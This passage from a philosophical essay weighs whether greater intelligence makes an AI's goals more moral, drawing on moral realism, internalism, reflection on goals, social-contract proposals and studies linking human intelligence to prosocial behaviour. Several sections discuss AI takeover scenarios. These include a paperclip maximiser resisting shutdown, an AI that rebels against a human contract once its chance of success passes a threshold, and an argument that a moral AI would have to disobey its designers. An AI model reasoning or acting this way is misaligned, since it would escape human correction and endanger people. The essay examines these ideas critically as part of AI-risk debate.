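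The essay's own argument is more cautious than Häggström's. It assumes moral realism and argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including moral ones. It also holds that believing something is wrong gives an agent a good reason and a motive not to do it, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. This argument is directed against Armstrong's claim that intelligence constrains goals very little. The essay accepts that it does not refute the weaker claim that some possible agent would pursue paperclips.

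Another commenter objects that each step describes only a tendency, and that several tendencies together don't make the conclusion "likely". Suppose, for illustration, that greater intelligence raises a mind's chance of having correct moral beliefs from 30% to 90%, but that only 20% of minds with correct moral beliefs have final goals that match those beliefs, and no other minds have good goals. The chance of good goals then triples from 6% to 18%, but a superintelligence would still probably lack them. So the essay gives realists some reason to think that intelligence makes good values more likely, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would probably have them.

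### Does a moral judgement have to motivate?

The argument relies on what Dung calls strong internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement always motivates. *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* (2014) describes conditional internalism, on which this connection holds only if the person meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or fully rational. A severely depressed man might know he ought to visit his sister in hospital but feel no inclination to go. His case is a problem for strong internalism, but conditional internalists can say that his depression has broken the usual connection.

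Conditional internalism is easier to believe but gives much weaker support to the argument about superintelligence. A machine need not be psychologically normal by human standards, and whether it is fully rational depends on what rationality includes. Many internalists also think other motives can outweigh the moral one, as a strong enough desire for paperclips might.

Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and tries to show that even this would not guarantee that a superintelligence acts morally. Critics of internalism usually appeal to the amoralist who writes excellent ethics papers. Strong internalists reply that she isn't making a real moral judgement when she says "I ought to keep my promise". She may not fully grasp the concept, or she may be using "ought" in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that other people call keeping the promise obligatory.

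On this view, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict that learning more ethics will make anyone behave better. Similarly, if we define a football fan as someone who wants a team to win, then every fan wants a team to win, but a statistician could still learn all the results without becoming a fan.

Dung imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for this and implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

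This reply shows that the premise that a superintelligence would know the moral truths is ambiguous. "Knowing" them could mean having moral competence, which intelligence plausibly brings, but the amoralist has that competence too and isn't motivated by it. It could also mean making genuine moral judgements, which a strong internalist thinks require motivation. Anyone with knowledge in this second sense would be motivated, but we can't then assume that intelligence is enough to have it. The argument works only if the same kind of knowledge comes with intelligence and also motivates whoever has it.

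A moral realist could answer that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement has missed something important about the world, so it can't be superintelligent. *The domain of orthogonality* similarly argues that moral truths that motivate anyone who grasps them would rule out many of the combinations of intelligence and goals on Bostrom's graph. Bostrom disagrees. He thinks a superb planner might never grasp such truths, and would be no less dangerous if we refused to call it "superintelligent".

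To show that dangerous agents would be good, the realist needs evidence that a mind without moral sensitivity would also be worse at science or strategy. Dung reports the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to what is ethically relevant may develop together, so that it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. If Railton is right, a superintelligence would probably have moral abilities by default. Dung replies that being able to tell what is right is different from having it as a goal.

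The evidence for internalism is also in some doubt. Philosophers on both sides often appeal to ordinary people's intuitions about whether someone could make a moral judgement and remain unmoved. Strandberg and Björklund tested these intuitions in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* and found that they gave surprisingly little support to the best-known versions of internalism. Ordinary people could be wrong, but internalists can't easily claim that everyone already shares their view.

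Designers could make internalism unnecessary by supplying the motivation themselves. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that an AI could have moral intentions without any of the feelings or desires that go with moral motivation, so requiring such intentions does not presuppose internalism. Häggström (2014) discusses Bostrom's "moral rightness" option, in which designers give a superintelligence the goal of doing whatever is morally right. This would still require moral truths to exist and the machine to be able to find them. But the machine would be good because people gave it a good goal, and its intelligence would only help it work out what that goal required.

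### Indifference to future Tuesdays

If only fully rational agents must follow their moral judgements, it matters whether a superintelligence would be fully rational. Both sides of this dispute use an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about any that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just a conventional name for a day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

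Some critics of the orthogonality thesis think this example counts against it. The man's preference seems plainly irrational, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent person would surely notice this and stop discounting pain on Tuesdays, and that a superintelligence would likewise notice that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

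Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because on his definition of intelligence the man can be highly intelligent but irrational. The disagreement is largely about two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality means reasoning well by standards that people can check without agreeing on what is worth wanting, such as weighing evidence properly and avoiding contradictions. Substantive rationality means responding correctly to the reasons that actually exist, for instance by wanting to avoid agony whenever it will happen. Parfit's man, whom most people would call mad, may be procedurally rational but is substantively irrational.

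Parfit uses the man to argue against subjectivism, the view that what people have reason to do depends ultimately on what they want. A subjectivist seems to have to say that the man has no reason to avoid Tuesday's agony, which Parfit thinks is absurd. The example works against subjectivism only if the man is not making a mistake that better information or logic would correct, so Parfit gives him true beliefs about pain, himself and the calendar. But this also makes him a bad example for critics of orthogonality, because there is no obvious mistake for more intelligence to fix.

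Greater intelligence would help him foresee that he changes his mind every week, but he would use that foresight to get the more painful operation. Suppose the Tuesday operation involves 10 units of pain and the Wednesday operation 2. On Monday he counts Tuesday's pain as zero, so he books the Tuesday operation. On Tuesday morning he compares 10 with 2 and wants to postpone it. If he foresaw this on Monday, he would still prefer the Tuesday operation, so his best plan would be to pay a large non-refundable deposit to stop himself from postponing. A paperclip maximiser would not even have this inconsistency, since its goal never changes.

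Critics can reply that reasoning lets people grasp new truths as well as remove inconsistencies, and that a mind brilliant at reasoning about everything else would be unlikely to fail only at reasoning about value. This suspicion is reasonable, and it is the best part of their case. A superintelligence that rejected the theory of evolution would be very surprising. But someone who rejects evolution will make bad predictions about fossils and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and those errors will give him reasons to think again. Parfit's man gets no such correction, because he predicts his Tuesdays perfectly. He has also lived through many painful ones, so he doesn't lack experience of how bad they are.

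The example therefore gives realists good reason to say that a perfectly rational mind would not make paperclips its only goal, but little reason to expect a very intelligent mind to be perfectly rational in that sense.

### Scott Aaronson on education

Aaronson's objection in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* relies less on metaethics than on what learning has done for people. He thinks people who accept the practical version of the orthogonality thesis should want education only for those who share their values and prefer everyone else to be ignorant. He admits the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, had never learned how. But he believes education has generally improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening empathy and leading to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

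Aaronson proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so a slightly smaller angle would mean that intelligence and good goals are weakly related. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and science but now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks that separating intelligence from good goals so completely normally takes some effort.

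Most of this is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Education may also improve people for a reason that would not apply to every mind. A slave-owner's daughter who reads a former slave's autobiography may turn against slavery because she already hates cruelty and had not realised how cruel slavery was. A paperclip maximiser could learn just as much from the book, but it would only gain a better understanding of how humans react to cruelty. So someone can consistently believe in education for human beings and worry about giving more knowledge to a machine that cares about no one.

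Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks the more moral side won partly because it attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. This is weak evidence, because the winning side included Stalin, and the Jewish scientists whom the Nazis drove out had reason to oppose Hitler whatever their intelligence.

Aaronson's point about modern AI is stronger. He doubts that anyone can describe ChatGPT as pursuing one fixed goal, since one could say that it aims to be friendly and helpful, or to predict the next word, or both, or neither. Future AIs may have partial or changeable goals too. He says he is enough of a moral realist to think that an AI whose goals included pursuing and applying wisdom would not kill people for the iron in their blood. He may well be right, but the AI would first need to have that goal, and nothing in his argument shows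 that intelligence alone would give it that goal.

### Would people welcome a morally correct superintelligence?

Suppose that all the premises are true and a superintelligence does whatever is objectively right. Whether people would like the result depends on what is right. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the superintelligence would kill everyone.

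Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people let almost the whole accessible universe become hedonium but keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for themselves. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. This compromise is possible only if designers can choose the machine's values. If moral truth compelled a superintelligence to maximise pleasure, the machine would convert our galaxy too.

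Other moral theories would have different drawbacks. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* considers AIs that follow Kant and treat every being capable of reason as an end, never merely as a means. These AIs would have a duty not to lie to people or kill them, but would not necessarily care whether people flourished. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a genuine moral agent would have to disobey its designers if their instructions conflicted with the moral truth. One likely conflict is over how the AI itself should be treated, because the designers may regard it as a mere tool.

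Most people are confident that killing everyone would be wrong, and their confidence is good evidence against any morality that implies otherwise, at least if human moral beliefs are roughly accurate. But roughly accurate beliefs can still include serious errors. A morally perfect superintelligence that arrived in Virginia in 1800 would have freed the slaves, and many slave-owners would have regarded that as a disaster. People today might feel the same about a machine that closed every factory farm.

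Dung accepts that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. In practice, though, people could not easily tell whether a machine had discovered a surprising moral truth or had bad values. A machine with great moral competence and bad values could offer excellent arguments for acting on those values.

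## Does the ability to question one's goals lead to better goals?

A mind might improve its goals without discovering any moral truths, just by thinking about what it wants. People who give up a foolish ambition have often asked themselves whether it was worth the trouble, and a far more intelligent mind should be able to ask the same question. Müller and Cannon use this idea against a common argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument with two premises:

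1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They mark the difference with the letters *g* for general and *i* for instrumental:

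1. Superintelligent (*g*) AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence (*i*) can go with any goals.

The conclusion no longer follows, because the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon say that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold only for the instrumental part of a generally intelligent mind, and the rest could still question the mind's goals.

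They then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, they doubt the second, because a general intelligence could reflect on its goals. A defender of the premise would have to say that such a mind could not reflect on its goals, would not do so, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Humans are a counterexample to all four claims, since people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

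If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human, has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. An adult does it when she lets a small child win at chess because she sees that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. They argue that a program that could widen the frame enough to consider its power supply should be able to widen it further and ask whether winning matters.

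Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a program to work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the program could reach the first conclusion but not the second.

### Being able to change and wanting to

Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the Go program could think all these thoughts. A superintelligence can consider any idea that a human can, but it may not accept it. Intelligence makes some ideas harder to accept, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "more important for winning at Go", the program would be right to conclude that nothing is more important than winning.

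A moral realist will say that importance doesn't depend on the program's goals. Häggström concedes that his reply fails if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey. He suspects that Müller and Cannon assume something like this without stating it. Without that assumption, they need another reason to think reflection would improve a machine's goals.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and he leaves open how often it would. Like Bostrom, he thinks it would rarely change them, because it would judge any new goal by its current ones.

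The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't move beyond its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and that its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This seems to make his answer true by definition, and Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible.

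Dung's simpler reply is that the ability to revise a goal is not a motive to revise it. Most non-smokers could take up smoking tomorrow, but that gives them no reason to. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser might fully understand that its goal is morally worthless and be able to rewrite it, but still want only paperclips.

Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply. They say that anyone who relies on it must show that moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. But the paperclip maximiser lacks only moral motivation and is still strongly motivated to make paperclips.

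Müller and Cannon are right that the two-premise argument must use "intelligence" in a single sense. Its defenders can do this by claiming that even a mind with the full range of human abilities could have almost any final goal. The argument is then valid, and the dispute is about whether that claim is true.

### How people change their deepest aims

The best evidence against the claim is that people change what they live for. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't convincing, because hunger strikers have starved to death for political causes. They still felt hungry, but food was evidently not the goal that all their other goals served. Dung also suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI even if they are connected in humans. This is more plausible, but it requires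 a relevant difference between AI and humans.

Häggström proposes that people don't clearly know what they want, so they try out different goals until something suits them, and other people influence them easily. A machine that knew exactly what it wanted would have no need to experiment. He says the closest human comparison to such a machine is an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. Yet many addicts wish they could stop, because they want other things besides the drug.

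A more important difference is that people start with many competing aims. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. Imagine a lawyer whose main ambition is to become rich. When his daughter falls seriously ill, he realises that he would much rather spend his time with her, so he leaves his firm. He has really changed what he lives for, but he could do so because he already loved her. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have no other goal to weigh against making them.

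Reflection can also make people worse. A young man may feel sorry for refugees but badly want to belong to a movement that hates them. If he thinks about this conflict, he may resolve it by teaching himself to despise refugees. His aims will then be more consistent but morally worse. So where reflection leads depends a great deal on which aims a person starts with and how strong they are.

An AI model trained on human writing may be more like the lawyer than the paperclip maximiser, because it has probably picked up many different human concerns. That makes it more reasonable to hope that reflection would improve its goals, but only because it started with some good ones. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold similarly expect superintelligent machines to be better than people at finding routes to the moral high ground, but they add that people would first have to tell them what to look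 for. This is difficult because people are confused about their own ideals.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a possible middle position. We can picture an AI's goal as moving through the space of possible goals whenever the AI revises it. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if moral truth compels every intelligent mind. In the middle position, it could settle in a moderate number of places, some good and some bad. Designers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good one, because making it more intelligent would not ensure that its goal settled there.

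### Railton on learning about morality

The objection would be stronger if minds needed moral sensitivity to become intelligent in the first place. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to what is ethically relevant develop together, an idea that Dung discusses.

Much of Railton's evidence comes from young children. An infant has to trust her eyes and ears before she has proof that they are reliable, or she would never learn anything. She also has to trust people before they have earned it, or she would never find out whom to trust. In their second year, children will try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without any promise of a reward. Toddlers who work with a partner share what they gain. By age three or four, children resist rules from people in authority that they think are harmful or unfair.

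Railton thinks this readiness to cooperate is a large part of human intelligence. He reports that a two-year-old working alone solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. But two-year-olds spontaneously work together on a task and share the reward, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. Such cooperation is how people come to have languages and can draw on what earlier generations learned.

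Railton also argues that moral judgement uses the same mental models that people use to predict each other. He asked his students at the University of Michigan about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In one case, a bystander can wave the five to safety, but another worker will see the wave, step onto the track and die. Between 70% and 90% of the students said the bystander should wave. In another case, the bystander can save the five only by beckoning a large man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Between 60% and 70% said the bystander should not beckon. When he asked how they would feel about a roommate who had done either, most said they would have less trust in one who had beckoned, but not in one who had waved.

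Railton calls these classroom polls only suggestive. They give some support to the idea that people judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it. But the polls are evidence about moral competence, and someone good at judging whom to trust could use that skill to choose victims.

The evidence about psychopaths comes closer to supporting Railton's argument. He cites research showing that they have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. However, he accepts that "Machiavellian" people, who manipulate others for their own ends, can be quite intelligent and succeed for a long time. He answers that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. No known human community relies mainly on the selfish strategy that Machiavellians favour in experimental games about trust.

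A selfish scientist can read everyone else's papers. An AI can do the same, so it could benefit from centuries of human cooperation without being cooperative itself.

Railton's hypothesis supports a tendency rather than a guarantee, because understanding what other people want is different from giving it any weight. He says an AI could do both without having human feelings. But only the understanding makes its predictions more accurate, which is why a fraudster can deceive people without giving any weight to what they want.

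In children, understanding and concern usually develop together, perhaps partly because children who never consider others soon lose their playmates. An AI that learned in a very different way might acquire the understanding without the concern. If Railton is right, we should expect minds that develop by cooperating with others to usually care about them. That would weaken the case for expecting a catastrophe, but it would not refute the orthogonality thesis.

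### Values from evolution

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that living things have values because they must constantly maintain themselves or die. Natural selection has given them quick ways of telling what is good or bad for them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it.

Heylighen thinks intelligence depends on values like these because they direct a mind's attention. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess could go roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, far too many for any computer to check. The real world offers even more possibilities, so a mind without a sense of what matters would be overwhelmed.

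This is a good argument that intelligence needs values of some kind, but a tiger's values would be enough. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and that at the most basic level an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring. AlphaZero doesn't need humane values to cope with the enormous number of possible chess games, only a learned estimate of which positions tend to lead to a win.

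Heylighen would reply that chess is much simpler than the world. He thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips could never list everything that might get in its way, from hurricanes and rust to nesting birds. But it wouldn't need a complete list, because it could learn from experience which obstacles usually matter, as a factory manager does.

Heylighen is more optimistic about language models, because they learn from human writing and developers select them for being useful to people. If someone asks a model to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to complete it with a statement that this is wrong than that it is a type of motor sport. A model asked to design a paperclip factory won't suggest human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, since they learn knowledge and values together.

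We can reasonably expect a model trained on ordinary human writing to know a lot about morality and usually give decent answers. But any good values it has come from the people who wrote the texts and the developers who trained it. Its intelligence helps it learn whatever patterns the texts contain. People have also written propaganda and speeches for murderers in novels, and a more capable model can imitate those better too. Heylighen's argument therefore allows for real concern for others, but that concern depends on what the model learned from. The argument doesn't show that intelligence would produce this concern in a mind that learned from different material.

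### Cooperation between unequal parties

Intelligent beings may also converge on similar moral rules because they need to live together, just as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies because they need to swim fast. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya suggests in *Against Coercion* that any intelligent social species would adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, since groups without such a rule tend to die out. She expects AIs to adopt human-friendly rules only as long as cooperation benefits both sides. The rule against killing also protects only members of the group, so humans have fought wars and slaughtered animals despite having had it for a very long time.

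An AI that became powerful enough to manage without people could delete whatever moral sense it had. Sekatskaya compares this to taking a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make a person stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, as Gandhi would refuse his pill, and a superintelligence that wholeheartedly cared about people might likewise refuse to delete its moral sense. This argument is convincing, but it only explains why a mind that already cares about others would keep caring.

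Sekatskaya has a separate proposal for AIs that never come to care about people. Humans would give them legal rights to continue existing and to own their computing resources, and in return the AIs would pay taxes and obey the law. Kiener reports in *Peter Railton’s Uehiro Lectures 2022* that Railton made a similar suggestion. Railton thinks of AI systems as allies, which are more than tools but not persons, and wants a new social contract to cover them.

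Kiener objects that the parties to a social contract normally have interests and can trust each other and hold each other accountable, and that none of this applies to AI systems in the ordinary sense. A friend who fails to help him move house has betrayed his trust, but a computer that breaks down hasn't. This is a fair objection to calling the arrangement a contract, but for safety it matters more whether an AI would have a reason to keep to it.

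Suppose keeping the contract is worth 60 units to an AI, and seizing power would be worth 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. An AI that considers only its own gain will keep the contract as long as its chance of success is below 60%. If it becomes strong enough to have a 90% chance, rebelling is worth 90 on average, so it will rebel. Now suppose the AI also cares about people, and the harm to them would lower the value of victory by 50. Even certain victory would then be worth only 50, so the AI would keep the contract however strong it became.

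Sekatskaya gives several reasons why a much stronger AI might keep the contract without caring about people. It would depend on them for electricity and computer chips, a war would be risky, and other AIs would help to defeat any AI that tried to take over. These reasons could easily hold for a while. But she accepts that an advanced AI might eventually automate all physical work, and then it would no longer need human labour. AIs could also make a contract among themselves that left people out, much as human laws protect people from each other but allow them to eat cattle. The United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations once it was strong enough. Sekatskaya doesn't claim that her contract would guarantee peace, because she thinks no such guarantee is possible.

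Hume saw the same difficulty in the eighteenth century. He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to ever make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently, but would not strictly owe them justice. If AI becomes far stronger than people, people will be in those creatures' position and will need the AI to have something like the humanity Hume had in mind.

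### Gewirth's argument from consistency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that even the strongest agent has to respect others, because it would otherwise contradict itself. His argument, from *Reason and Morality* (1978), goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good.
2. Achieving almost any purpose requires freedom and some basic well-being, so every agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
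3. An agent must therefore hold that it has a right to them, and that others ought not to take them away.
4. It claims this right simply because it is an agent with purposes, so it must accept that every other such agent has the same right.

If this argument works, agents must cooperate even when they don't benefit from it. The argument doesn't depend on how powerful an agent is, so it would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person. A paperclip maximiser needs to be free from interference, so it would have to respect human freedom and well-being. People would then be much safer, even if it felt no affection for them.

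The weak point is the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess player who needs to keep her queen tries to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could try to stop people from switching it off without believing that they would be wrong to do so. It could then interfere with them without contradicting itself.

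Gewirth would say that an agent can't regard its freedom as necessary and also accept that others may take it away. But the machine need not be content with losing its freedom. It could do everything in its power to prevent people from interfering and still make no moral claim against them. Even if Gewirth were right that this is inconsistent, the machine would need a reason to care. It would have a reason to correct mistakes that lead it to make fewer paperclips, but this one might not have that effect.

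## Are more intelligent people morally better?

Intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, since many clever people are criminals, but data can show whether it makes good values more likely in humans. The largest study comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) compared the scores of 1.2 million people with official records of their later behavior. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*, people who scored one standard deviation higher (about 15 IQ points) were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own an environmentally friendly car.

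These percentages are relative, so they don't mean that 40 more people in every hundred gave to charity. The working paper, Elinder and Erixson (2023), has almost the same results and gives the absolute differences. About 17% of the men gave to charity, and those who scored one standard deviation higher were 7.1 percentage points more likely to give. The difference was 12.8 points for voting, where the overall rate was about 43%, and 1.7 points for cars, where it was about 12%.

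The records also measure charity and voting narrowly. A man counted as a giver if he made at least one registered gift of 200 kronor (about $20) in four years. He had to tell the charity his personal identity number, so someone who only put cash in a collecting tin every week would have counted as giving nothing. Voting meant taking part in the 2009 European Parliament election, whichever party he chose. The car could belong to anyone in his household. Elinder and Erixson say only that these behaviours have a prosocial element, meaning they partly benefit other people.

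Intelligent men might also behave better because they come from better-off or more public-spirited families. To test this, Elinder and Erixson compared the brothers in 5,890 pairs of male twins. Scoring one standard deviation higher in intelligence than a twin brother went with a 26% higher likelihood of giving, 11% for voting and 13% for cars. The link with voting was less than half as strong as it was among twins in general, and the result for cars was barely statistically significant. Family background therefore seems to explain much of the original pattern, but not all of it. Twins can differ in their genes or in what happens to them, so this comparison doesn't prove that intelligence caused the better behaviour.

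The men's motives are harder to measure. In a separate survey, 581 men who had taken the enlistment test rated their own altruism. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. Of two men picked at random, the higher scorer would rate himself more altruistic roughly 55% of the time. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, found a stronger link among 759 students in China, for whom the equivalent figure is about 59%. They also used a questionnaire, with items such as having listened to friends' complaints.

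### Honesty, callousness and crime

Larger studies of personality found a much weaker link. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, pooled studies with 162,636 participants in all. One of the traits they examined, honesty–humility, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Its correlation with intelligence was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among its components, only lack of greed had even a small correlation, at 0.06.

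*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combined 143 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people) and found no meaningful relation between intelligence and any of the three. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) found a tiny negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, −0.07, and somewhat larger negative correlations with two disorders that involve persistent antisocial behaviour.

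| Trait or disorder | Correlation with intelligence | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty–humility | 0.02 | 32,165 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | 104,048 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Altruism (one questionnaire) | −0.07 | 28,635 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Compassion (another questionnaire) | 0.10 | 3,044 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | 1,901 | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* |
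| Narcissism | 0.02 | 2,634 | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* |
| Psychopathy | −0.08 | 34,253 | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* |
| Conduct disorder | −0.11 | 23,171 | Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −0.13 | 2,151 | Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues |

A correlation of −0.08 is very weak. If you picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would have the lower psychopathy score only about 52% of the time. This small link comes from the impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal side of psychopathy, which seems slightly weaker in more intelligent people. Intelligence had no relation to superficial charm, grandiosity or a tendency to manipulate people.

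The size of the link between intelligence and psychopathy is somewhat uncertain. When *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* merged the original data from seven studies (966 people), the correlation was −0.32. The paper gives more weight to its larger analysis, which seems reasonable, but the difference between the two results remains unexplained.

People may not describe themselves accurately on personality questionnaires. Intelligent people might judge their own honesty by a stricter standard, which would hide a real difference in honesty. They might also be better at working out which answers look good, which would exaggerate the difference.

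The evidence about crime doesn't depend on self-reports. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues cite many studies in which people with lower intelligence were more likely to break the law, had longer criminal careers and were more often violent in prison. They also cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Ttofi and colleagues, which found that higher intelligence protected against offending.

However, intelligent offenders may be better at avoiding arrest. For conduct disorder and antisocial personality disorder, Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues left out studies that measured antisocial behaviour only by legal records such as convictions. They still found a negative link with intelligence, so avoiding arrest probably isn't the whole explanation, although clever children may also be good at hiding what they do from parents and psychiatrists. Oppositional defiant disorder, in which children persistently argue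 with and defy adults, instead had a small positive correlation with intelligence (0.06).

### Cooperating when it pays

Economists study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play repeatedly, though, a player who defects may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

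Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared repeated games run at many American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average SAT score, a common measure of ability at entry. The universities also differ in wealth and culture, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about individual students.

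Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a better test by forming groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar. At first, the groups cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose until it was almost universal in the more intelligent groups, and fell in the others. *Cooperative smarts* (2015) describes the strategies behind this result. More than half of the low scorers always defected, while almost none of the high scorers did. About 67% of the high scorers used strategies that begin by cooperating and punish defection, compared with about 45% of the low scorers.

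The difference disappeared when each game was likely to end sooner. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that your partner cooperates until you defect and then always defects. If there is always a 75% chance of another round, you can expect to earn $12 in total by cooperating, but only $8 by defecting from the start. If the chance is only 25%, you can expect $4 by cooperating and about $5.33 by defecting. A selfish player who understood the game would therefore cooperate in the long game and defect in the short one.

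This suggests that the more intelligent players cooperated more mainly because they were better at seeing which choices earned them more. If they had done so because they cared more about their partners, they should have kept cooperating more than others even when it no longer earned them more. In further experiments, Proto and his colleagues found that agreeable people cooperated more than others only for a while, whereas the effect of intelligence lasted. Agreeableness seems to help people start cooperating, but understanding the game matters more for whether they continue.

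More intelligent people are not consistently more generous in experiments where players have less to gain from cooperating, such as one-round prisoner's dilemmas and games in which one person decides how to split money with a stranger. Elinder and Erixson cite nine laboratory studies of intelligence and giving or cooperation. Four found that more intelligent people were less generous or cooperative, three found that they were more so, and two found no relation. In one of the four, by Kanazawa and Fontaine, more intelligent people defected more often in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

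### Which explanations involve moral improvement?

In *Smarter People Are More Prosocial*, Stewart-Williams suggests several possible explanations for the Swedish results. A clever man might give more to charity than his less clever twin because he finds it easier to imagine what a famine is like for people he will never meet. Intelligent people may also learn moral norms faster, reason better about morality, or better understand the benefits of mutual cooperation.

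Seeing things from other people's point of view improves moral competence, but it improves moral motivation only if it also makes someone care more. In the Chinese study, differences in empathy accounted statistically for about 29% of the link between intelligence and helping. But Guo and colleagues used a single empathy score that combined understanding other people's perspectives with feeling sympathy and distress for them, so their result can't show whether the more intelligent students cared more or just understood more. The link reversed among the most mindful students, those who paid most attention to the present moment. Guo and colleagues suggest that calm acceptance may prevent the distress that moves people to help.

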